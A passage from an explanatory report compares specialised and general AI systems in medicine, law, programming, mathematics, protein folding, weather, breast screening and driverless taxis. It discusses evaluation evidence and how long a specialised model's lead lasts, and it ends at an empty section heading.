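The remaining possible explanations are the judges and the product. In the Nature Medicine study, AI models marked HealthBench answers against fixed criteria, while in the preprint, specialists picked the better of two answers. A specialist may value a concise answer that misses several items on a checklist. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the autumn of 2025 and June 2026. The NYU team typed its questions into OpenEvidence's website, while Feng and colleagues used automated access that the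 company provided. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, and each could explain much of the difference.

### A test of harmful advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions, tests whether AI advice is dangerous. It uses 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 doctors rated how much good or harm each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, would do in those cases. The researchers then checked which actions an AI system recommended and which it left out. They also wrote 1,000 variants of the cases, changing details that should make no difference to the advice.

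A July 2026 update added results for four medical products: OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where a system failed to mention something the patient needed.

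This is the best evidence that medical products have an advantage, because the questions did not come from either side's users and specialists had settled the right answers beforehand. But vendors had to agree to take part, and UpToDate was not included. Some systems also took the test after the researchers had published sample cases, which a vendor could have used for practice. To check for this, the researchers trained two models on the published cases. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, and no system in the main test showed that pattern.

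When the prompt encouraged complete recommendations, the general models improved and the medical products got worse, but the products stayed ahead. Teams of general models did better than single ones. Some of the products' lead therefore comes from software that developers could also build around a general model.

Smaller studies have mixed results. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, doctors at several hospitals rated answers without knowing which tool had produced them. They preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to OpenEvidence and to Prof. Valmed, which is certified in Europe as a medical device. In *Battle of the Bots*, a test of 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, OpenEvidence and Microsoft's general assistant Copilot ranked highest, closely followed by ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

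OpenEvidence cites real papers, but they don't always support what it says. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) looked up all 4,979 references in its replies to 150 prompts and could not confirm that any were invented. The study did not check whether the papers supported OpenEvidence's claims. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports errors including misread research and a dangerously high drug dose.

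### What would settle it

A decisive study would use questions that don't favour any system. Researchers could record every clinical question that doctors at several hospitals put to any tool or colleague during a month, and keep the questions private until the test is over. All the systems would answer in the same week, through the interface a doctor would use. The general models would answer once on their own and once with a search engine for the same medical literature the specialised products use, to show whether a hospital could build something equally good itself.

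Specialists would compare the answers in pairs, and pharmacists or librarians would check whether each cited paper supports the claim. The researchers would decide beforehand how to score refusals. A funder with no product to sell would recruit and pay the judges, because vendors and hospitals with their own chatbots have an interest in the results.

None of this is technically hard, but it needs the vendors' cooperation. Nadler told STAT that OpenEvidence would give researchers automated access case by case, if they let the company advise them on how to run the test and didn't use multiple-choice exams. Doximity also intends to be selective. OpenEvidence's conditions are reasonable in themselves, but a vendor that chooses who tests its product will tend to choose researchers it expects to report good results.

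### The same question in law

Lawyers have a stronger reason than doctors to want a specialised product. A chatbot that invents a court case can get its user into trouble with a judge. By October 2025, there were more than 370 reported instances of court submissions with invented citations or faulty analysis from AI. Legal-research companies argue that products built on vetted databases avoid these errors.

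*VLAIR* (2025), a report from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested that argument on 200 questions about American law. Law firms wrote the questions and reference answers. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of practising lawyers answered the questions. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them, giving 50% of the weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the cited sources and 10% to presentation.

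All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products did slightly better than ChatGPT, mostly because they scored 6 points higher on sources, which is worth 2.4 points of the overall score. Their accuracy averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT's.

Two of the published questions show the difference. The first was about the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions, which the government prints in its official register. The legal products all gave the right answer, while ChatGPT suggested checking the election commission's website. The second was how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial help. ChatGPT found the two states with a law still in force, though it cited only an article about them. The legal products missed at least one state, and none mentioned Colorado, which had just repealed its law. ChatGPT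 searches the open web by default, which helps with recent changes, while legal products often search only their own databases.

The report leaves out the products that most lawyers use. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to the legal-technology blog LawSites. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores probably favour products whose makers were happy with their results. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* suggests that the big companies had more to lose, since falling short by even one point would look bad. It also notes that a question-and-answer test ignores much of what a legal product offers, such as connections to a firm's own documents.

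The comparison with lawyers is less impressive than it looks. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which tended to lose marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer, and nobody sent their work back for improvement as a supervising partner might. The test also excluded research for court filings, where invented citations have done the most damage. A small firm could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT is good enough for a first look at a question if somebody checks the sources before relying on them.

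Some doctors already divide their work similarly. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a centre for research and education and took no part in the Nature Medicine study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases. This fits the evidence on sources fairly well, though the UW–Madison researchers' finding about a dangerous dose suggests that the look-ups need checking too.

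### Effects on patients and clients

All these studies score answers, and none measures whether patients recover better, or clients win more cases or pay less, when their doctor or lawyer uses a specialised product instead of a general chatbot. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of the medical systems improves patient outcomes.

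In a randomised study by the NOHARM researchers, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for some of the test cases. The doctors did better when they could use GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone, but still worse than many AI systems working by themselves, because they often left out good advice the AI had given them. The plans were not used to treat patients, so the study cannot show how they would have affected patients' health.

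Kucharski describes a study of a decision-support tool built on a language model, covering almost 1,500 real consultations in Kenyan clinics. The tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of consultations. But testing the tool alone would not have shown how clinicians used its advice. They ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes, and when they did act on its advice, they were more likely to adopt a harmful recommendation than a helpful one.

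Jonathan Chen of Stanford, one of the NOHARM researchers, doubts that conventional trials can keep up, because the technology changes before a trial lasting years can finish. Nadler and Oermann, who agree on little else, both propose following patients in ordinary care instead. Researchers could compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths at hospitals that happened to adopt different tools, though they would have to allow for other differences between the hospitals. Law firms could similarly compare how long matters take and what clients pay, but Vals AI's report measured only the quality of the answers and how long they took to produce.

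## How long does a specialised model's lead last?

In three cases with clear dates, from law, competitive programming and mathematics, a specialised system led general models for between three months and a year. A developer can extend the lead by rebuilding its system on a newer general model. The legal-software company Harvey is the easiest example to follow, because it has trained its own models twice and published scores both times.

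### Harvey's first lead

Winston Weinberg, a lawyer, and Gabe Pereyra, an AI researcher, founded Harvey after trying GPT-3 on 100 questions about renting that people had posted on Reddit. Lawyers said they would have sent 86 of the answers to a client unedited. Research into past court decisions proved harder. OpenAI's *Harvey* recounts that the startup tried fine-tuning general models and then retrieval, and found both inadequate. Weinberg said retrieval could answer simple questions in areas a lawyer didn't know well, but a litigator is looking for material to support an argument.

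Harvey and OpenAI therefore trained a custom model on American court decisions, starting with Delaware's and eventually adding about 10 billion tokens. Lawyers at ten large firms compared its answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. Weinberg said they usually did so because its answers were longer and more complete. The result probably overstates the benefit of the training, because Harvey's system also included its own case-law search, as Weinberg told LawSites in May 2024, and OpenAI did not report whether GPT-4 had anything similar.

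That August, Harvey published its own test in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024). The tasks, such as finding contradictions in a set of trial exhibits, come from the time entries that lawyers write when they bill clients. Each task has a marking scheme that awards points for what a good answer contains and deducts them for faults such as invented facts. Harvey's system scored 74%. The general models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, scored about 60%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). Harvey wrote the tasks and marking schemes and also built the winning system, so the lead of about 14 points is best read as an upper estimate.

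Harvey's lead was gone within nine months. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models, three of them from OpenAI's competitors, beat its original system once they were fitted into its software. The software helped them, so the result can't be credited to the general models alone. But Harvey explained that general models had become much better at legal reasoning, so it could concentrate on other things, such as using a firm's own knowledge. By February 2026 the latest general models, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored about 90% on the test, 16 points above Harvey's 2024 system.

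Harvey responded by offering models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's and sending each task to whichever suited it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was good at drafting but poor at the rules on hearsay evidence. By spring 2026, *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, described the company as a platform rather than a legal chatbot.

In OpenAI's account of the case-law model, Pereyra advised other founders to "build for where the models are going to be". Two years later, in *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a talk to founders, he said that further training in the early years had not been worth doing, because any gain "quickly got absorbed by the next pre-trained model".

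### Tenet

Harvey went back to training its own model in 2026, and Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Tenet, Nashville, Legal Innovators +* (2026) reported the result, Tenet, on 21 August. Pereyra's explanation is that open-weight models had become good enough to start from. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* adds a commercial reason. Harvey was paying OpenAI, Anthropic and Google every time it used their models, and all of them could compete with it for customers. (OpenAI is also one of Harvey's investors.)

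Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments over two months. Each round of the training worked like this:

1. The model attempted eight assignments, eight times each. For every attempt it searched a client's files and wrote the documents that the assignment asked for.
2. A second model, Kimi 2.6, marked the attempts against each assignment's list of criteria. An attempt earned more for meeting more criteria and for solving more of the underlying legal issues, with a bonus for a perfect result.
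3. The software compared the eight attempts at the same assignment and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely. It compared them only with one another because a mediocre mark may be excellent on a hard assignment. Shorter documents got a small advantage.

Harvey says it used no customer data, since its clients' files are confidential. Its lawyers had to invent the files, which is difficult when one company sale can involve 10,000 contracts that must fit together. Pereyra said a colleague solved this by first listing the legal problems a good lawyer should find, then using AI to generate a set of documents containing them. The list also served as the marking scheme.

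Fireworks AI, which ran the training with Harvey, published the main results. The first two tests are Harvey's own, and count a task as passed only if the work meets all its criteria.

| Test | Kimi K3, the base model | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark, general legal work | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Mercor's corporate-law tasks | 58.8% | 74.0% |
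| Crosby's contract-negotiation tasks | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| Cost per task, Legal Agent Benchmark | $5.62 | $5.92 |

The gain of 9 percentage points in the first row nearly doubles the number of finished tasks for almost the same money, so the cost of each fully correct task falls from about $52 to about $30. The gain of 2 points on contracts is one task, because that test has only 50 tasks.

Requiring a model to meet every criterion also magnifies small improvements. If a task has 50 criteria and mistakes fall at random, a model that meets 95.7% of criteria will finish about 11% of tasks, and one that meets 96.8% will finish about 20%. Real mistakes cluster, so these figures are rough, but Tenet's doubled pass rate could reflect an improvement of only about one percentage point in the share of criteria met.

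Harvey's harness alone accounts for about 9 of the 15 points gained on Mercor's tasks, and training for the rest. The Crosby result better isolates the effect of training, because Harvey used Crosby's standard harness.

Harvey or its partner reported all of these scores. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Harvey ran Tenet itself but took the base model's score from a different organisation, Vals AI. Even by Harvey's account, Tenet came second on that benchmark when it was released and first only on the contracts version.

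Tenet has probably slipped down the rankings since then. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a leaderboard for a revised version of the benchmark, with 27.1%. Kimi K3 scored 12.9%, and Tenet was not listed. If Tenet had kept its 9-point advantage over Kimi K3, it would have scored about 22% and come sixth. Harvey doesn't depend on Tenet. A month after announcing it, the company was drafting documents with GPT-6 Astra, a general model, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

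### A simple model of the lead

Three quantities determine how long a lead like Harvey's lasts. Suppose the best general model's score on a test rises by *r* points a month, specialising a base model adds *g* points, and that base model is *d* months behind the best general model.

When the specialised model comes out, its base is *r* × *d* points behind the frontier, and specialising adds *g* points. Its lead is *g* − *r* × *d* points, so it leads only if *g* is larger than *r* × *d*. If nobody rebuilds it, the frontier gains *r* points on it every month, and the lead ends after (*g* − *r* × *d*) / *r* months.

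General models' scores on BigLaw Bench rose from 60% with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 90% with GPT-5, released in August 2025, which suggests that *r* is about 2 points a month. The table uses that rate throughout.

| Points from specialising (*g*) | Months behind (*d*) | Lead at release | Lead ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 14 points | 7 months |
| 9 | 3 | 3 points | 1.5 months |
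| 9 | 5 | none (1 point behind) | never led |

The first row uses the numbers from Harvey's 2024 system, and the predicted seven months is close to the actual figure of less than nine. BloombergGPT was an extreme case of the last row, because its financial training closed only a small part of the gap to GPT-4, a far more capable model released in the same month. The middle row combines Tenet's 9-point gain with an invented lag of three months. It is an illustration, not a forecast for Tenet, because Tenet's gain comes from a different test with a different rate of progress.

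The answer depends heavily on that rate. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reports results from a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 8.6%, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 15.0%, a gain of about 3.2 points a month. At that speed, a model with *g* = 9 and *d* = 3 would be slightly behind on the day it came out.

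The same leaderboard includes a specialised model with no lag. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a legal version of GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI now sells one built on GPT-6.2, called Astra for Law, which leads with 20.8%, 5.8 points more than the general model. Some of the gain may come from its built-in legal search index. Without updates, a lead of that size would last less than two months at the recent rate, but OpenAI updated the legal version in the same month as the general one.

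The main way to keep a lead is to rebuild the model regularly. A company that rebuilds every *m* months has its smallest lead just before each new version, when the old one is *d* + *m* months out of date. It therefore stays ahead permanently if *g* is larger than *r* × (*d* + *m*). With *g* = 14, *r* = 2 and no lag, rebuilding every six months is enough. With *g* = 9, *r* = 2 and a lag of three months, the company would have to rebuild every six weeks.

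Specialising each new base model is getting more realistic, because a company can reuse its test, practice assignments and training software each time. Pereyra says Harvey now rents most of the training software it would once have had to write. General developers have large economies of scale in training, but a specialist does not need to match them if it can keep building on their models.

Scores also don't rise in a straight line near the top of a test. On Vals AI's *LegalBench*, an older collection of legal reasoning tasks, the best three models in October 2026 were within 0.3 points of one another, at about 88%. When scores are that close, a specialised model is more likely to be tied with the general ones than overtaken by them. The gain from specialising can shrink too, since a better base model may already know much of what the extra training would teach it.

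A model's cost may also matter more than its score. Harvey fine-tuned another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to pull facts from large sets of documents. It reports slightly better answers and much better citations than the strongest rival, at about a tenth of the cost. Fireworks AI reports that a fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 finished 15 of 100 legal tasks for a total of $84. A firm with a million routine contracts to read could sensibly buy a model like that even if it trailed the frontier for years.

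### Competitive programming

OpenAI ran something close to a controlled test of a specialised model's lead, because it built both the specialised model and its general competitor. For the September 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, OpenAI trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming and called the result o1-ioi. It also wrote software that collected many attempts at each problem, tested them on inputs the model had generated, and chose 50 to submit. OpenAI described the system in its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

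Under the contest's rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points, close to the middle of the field. OpenAI later ran o3, its next general reasoning model, on the same six problems without the hand-built selection software, and it scored 396, enough for a gold medal. o3 had learned one of the tricks by itself, which was to write a slow but simple program for a problem and use it to check the answers of its faster one.

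Ratings on Codeforces, a site that ranks programmers much as chess players are ranked, provide a test of the formula. o1 had a rating of 1673, o1-ioi 2214 and o3 2724. Only 134 points of o1-ioi's 541-point lead over o1 came from the extra training, and the rest came from the selection software. OpenAI published o1's rating in September 2024 and o3's in December, so the rating rose by about 350 points a month from o1 to o3. By the formula, o1-ioi's lead would last about a month and a half.

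The lead lasted three months, or seven if counted to April 2025, when o3 became available to customers. The formula assumes steady progress, but general models improve in jumps, so a specialised model keeps its lead until the next big release, then loses it all at once.

OpenAI trained o3 heavily on programming, so it wasn't a purely general model. This is partly how general models catch up. The training that set o1-ioi apart became part of standard training, and customers got it in a model that could also do unrelated tasks, such as writing a letter.

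### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024 two systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It learned by attempting millions of problems and training on the proofs that Lean accepted. AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. It combines a language model that suggests extra lines and points with a program that works out what follows from them. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

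General models were still far behind in March 2025, when *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested leading reasoning models on that year's American olympiad, which also requires full proofs. Most earned less than 5% of the marks. In July 2025, however, a version of Google's Gemini and an unreleased OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the international olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit. AlphaProof's lead therefore lasted between eight and twelve months.

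It is debatable how general the winners were. OpenAI described its entry as a general reasoning model that it hadn't built for the contest. Google had given its version of Gemini extra training on theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions to learn from and some hints about how to approach olympiad problems. That makes it specialised in the broad sense, but not a narrow system.

A system built for Lean by the company Harmonic also solved five of the six olympiad problems in 2025. A computer had checked its proofs, which is very useful to a mathematician who would otherwise have to read them. General models could now solve olympiad problems too, but specialised systems were not clearly worse at them.

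As far as outsiders can tell, the models behind new mathematical results by 2026 were general ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems, and OpenAI sells the same model for programming, office work and web browsing. The most famous proofs of the autumn came from unreleased models, which are harder to classify. Anthropic credits an internal version of Claude with the core of its October algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

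A model that can take on thousands of problems from different branches of mathematics that way is not narrow and needs little custom harness. It may still have had a lot of extra training in mathematics, and only the companies know how much. The specialised tool that has lasted is Lean, which general models now use to check their proofs.

### Training on one firm's private data

A specialised model should keep its lead longest where general models can't learn the task. Court decisions, olympiad problems and programming contests are public, so every developer can train on them, but a law firm's past deals are private. Pereyra says Harvey expects the lasting value to come from helping firms train on their own data.

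A hypothetical hedge fund has fifteen years of notes in which its analysts marked which news stories were relevant to its investments. The notes reflect the fund's own strategy, so another fund would have marked the same stories differently. The fund takes an open-weight model that is three months behind the frontier, trains it on the notes, and gains 10 points over the original version.

If general models improved at this task by 2 points a month, the fund's lead would last two months. But a new general model reads the news better without learning anything about this fund's preferences, so the rate might be only half a point a month, and the lead would last 17 months. The fund would have to keep adding notes as its strategy changed, because the old ones would teach the model a strategy the fund had given up.

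The fund could also give its notes to a general model through retrieval, so a specialised model should be compared with that option. The nearest published test is Harvey's firm-knowledge experiment. Harvey and a partner, Engram, built an imaginary law firm with about 100 million tokens of client files and trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, to navigate them. General models without that training searched the files again for every question.

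In this test, private training cut the cost of each question by 90%, but the trained model finished tasks only about as well as leading frontier models. Training might improve performance more at a real firm if its files reflect more unwritten habits than the invented ones used here.

The practical obstacle is getting real files. Pereyra recalled that law firms used to ask for proof that training on their data would work, then refused to supply the data needed to prove it. He says the invented files have solved this problem, and firms are now asking to try training on their own files. The price may put off smaller firms. In 2024 Weinberg said a custom tax system for the accounting firm PwC, which draws on PwC's own material and experts, could cost more than $5 million to develop.

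Law firms also often act for competing clients and must keep one client's secrets from the lawyers working for another, a problem that hedge funds mostly don't have. Weinberg warned in the same interview that training a single model on all of a firm's documents would leak information between clients. Retrieval software can check a lawyer's permissions before it fetches a document. Once a model has been trained on that document, there is no equally simple way to hide its contents from some users, so a firm may have to train several models or leave out its most sensitive files.

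## Where have specialised systems succeeded?

Specialised AI has succeeded most clearly at predicting protein structures, forecasting the weather, screening for breast cancer and driving taxis. In all four fields, developers could check a system's output against real-world results, such as a structure measured in a laboratory or the weather a week later. General models have not replaced any of these systems, although Waymo's taxis now use a component trained with a general model.

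### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

Researchers had already tried two approaches, as *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper on the system's second version, explains. Simulating the physical forces took too much computing even for medium-sized proteins. Looking for clues in evolution worked better, but the predictions were still far less accurate than laboratory measurements. AlphaFold 2 builds on the evolutionary approach:

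1. Software searches genetic databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
2. A neural network looks for positions that tend to change together. If a large amino acid at position 12 usually comes with a small one at position 80, and the reverse, the two probably touch in the folded protein.
3. The network turns these clues into a position for each atom, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. It learned to do this from structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

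The evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), an independent contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not made public. Entrants have three weeks to return a prediction, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and assessors compare it with the measured structure. Because the structures are unpublished, no model can have memorised them, whereas language models may have memorised answers to the medical exams used to test them.

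In 2020 AlphaFold 2 averaged 88 on CASP's main score across 96 targets. The score is the average of four percentages, the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. A prediction with shares of 70%, 90%, 96% and 100% would score 89. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* puts AlphaFold 2's typical error at about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

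That result is six years old, and the contest has moved on to harder problems. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the 2024 round, describes predicting the structure of single proteins as largely solved since 2020. AlphaFold 3, which can also handle molecules other than proteins, first appeared in that round. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found it slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2 at predicting how several proteins fit together, but the difference disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate a very large number of predictions to choose from. AlphaFold 3 did better on the easier targets but not on the harder ones.

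Biologists often use AlphaFold by looking up one of the more than 200 million protein structure predictions that Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published. A laboratory studying an unfamiliar protein can start from the predicted shape and run experiments on the parts that matter. A correct shape also helps chemists look for a drug that binds to the protein, but finding out whether the drug is safe and effective still takes years of trials.

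### Weather forecasting

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate, step by step, how the air in each box will change. A learned forecaster is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. It typically predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

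In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast weather model beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In 2024 its GenCast model beat the European centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows how likely different outcomes are, on about 97% of 1,320 measures.

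The European centre has since built its own learned model, AIFS, and has run it alongside the physics model since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a gain of about one day for sunshine reaching the ground and for wind at 100 metres, roughly the height of a wind turbine, so a six-day forecast from AIFS is about as good as a five-day forecast from the physics model. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) finds a similar gain for ocean wave height, with errors about 10% smaller.

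Learned models are not better than physics-based ones everywhere, though. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) cites the two 50-member ensembles' scores for wind speed near the ground. AIFS was significantly better in the tropics and north of them, but worse south of them. The centre upgraded both systems in May 2026, so the gap may now be different.

AIFS also depends on physics-based systems, including the one it often beats. Its developers trained it on records for 1979 to 2018, which a different physics-based system had produced by combining old observations with calculations, according to *MAUSAM* (2025). Each AIFS forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather made by the system it often beats. The comparison between the two could be circular where that estimate also serves as the correct answer, as it did for wind at 100 metres. The results for sunshine and waves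 are more convincing because the researchers checked them against satellites and, for waves, also buoys.

### Breast screening

The same kind of product has both failed and succeeded in breast screening. In 1998 the American drug regulator approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at. Radiologists hardly used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payments for mammograms read with it. By 2008 they were using it on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, and it was costing more than $400 million a year.

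*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that American radiologists read with detection software and 129,807 that they read without it. The software made no difference to the number of cancers found. Radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, although Lehman and colleagues urge caution about that subgroup. Two earlier American studies had also found no benefit.

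The likely reason is the number of false marks. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues considered, the software leads radiologists to one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but they have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 other marks to find it. Radiologists were also more likely to pass over a visible abnormality when the software had not marked it.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a much newer system, Transpara, which uses a neural network trained on mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without the software. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas, as the older products had.

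| | Older software, US practice | Transpara, MASAI trial |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Observational, 625,625 mammograms | Randomised, 105,915 women |
| Cancers found per 1,000 (with v without) | 4.1 v 4.1 | 6.4 v 5.0 |
| Share of cancers caught | 85.3% v 87.3% | 80.5% v 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% v 91.4% | 98.5% v 98.5% |

The shares of cancers caught cannot be compared between the two studies, because the Swedish researchers counted cancers that appeared within two years of screening and the Americans counted only those within one year. However, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that within MASAI, the AI group did better on this measure while radiologists did 44% less reading.

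The most important recent result concerns interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These cancers tend to be more dangerous, so a drop in their number is better evidence of benefit than extra cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, a 12% reduction that could easily be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly succeeded, as the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

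Screening found cancer in roughly 74 more women in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next round of screening would probably have found many of the other cancers, so those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some women may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that their cancer would never have caused them trouble. The position paper from the European Cancer Prevention Organization argues that overdiagnosis is unlikely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow very slowly. The higher share of cancers caught doesn't settle the question either, because overdiagnosed cancers also raise that share.

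MASAI has still shown that the software can take over much of the reading without making screening noticeably worse, which is valuable in countries short of radiologists. Better software may not improve screening much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of the interval cancers.

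### Waymo

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about three, compared with an expected 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

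The company publishes the data behind these figures, and outsiders have reached broadly similar conclusions. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and finds that Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage was much smaller in San Francisco (35%), and in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than people, though on a small sample. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury.

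The human drivers in Waymo's comparison include drunk and exhausted ones, so beating their average is easier than beating a careful driver. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo had problems in autumn 2026. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, and describes a taxi that drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California barred Waymo from freeways there from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026), and Waymo stopped its freeway trips elsewhere. It then recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes and, separately, over a failure to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Federal regulators are also asking why its taxis kept passing stopped school buses after an earlier recall (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under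 NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

The taxis are still highly specialised. They use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, along with detailed maps made in advance. Waymo used to have separate models for jobs such as spotting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company has since moved to fewer, larger models, all still built for driving. A separate safety system checks every path the main system proposes and can block it.

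Waymo's taxis use general AI as an adviser. One component, trained with Google's general model Gemini, looks at unusual scenes and passes hints to the rest of the system. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can prompt the car to take another route, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo considers models of this kind too slow to control the car and too weak at judging space. In its 2026 post, it calls them crucial for scenes such as a police officer giving hand signals, but three months later it was recalling its cars over how they handled such signals. Human drivers understand these signals without special training, so the taxis have a milder form of the expert systems' brittleness.

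### Systems that nobody calls AI

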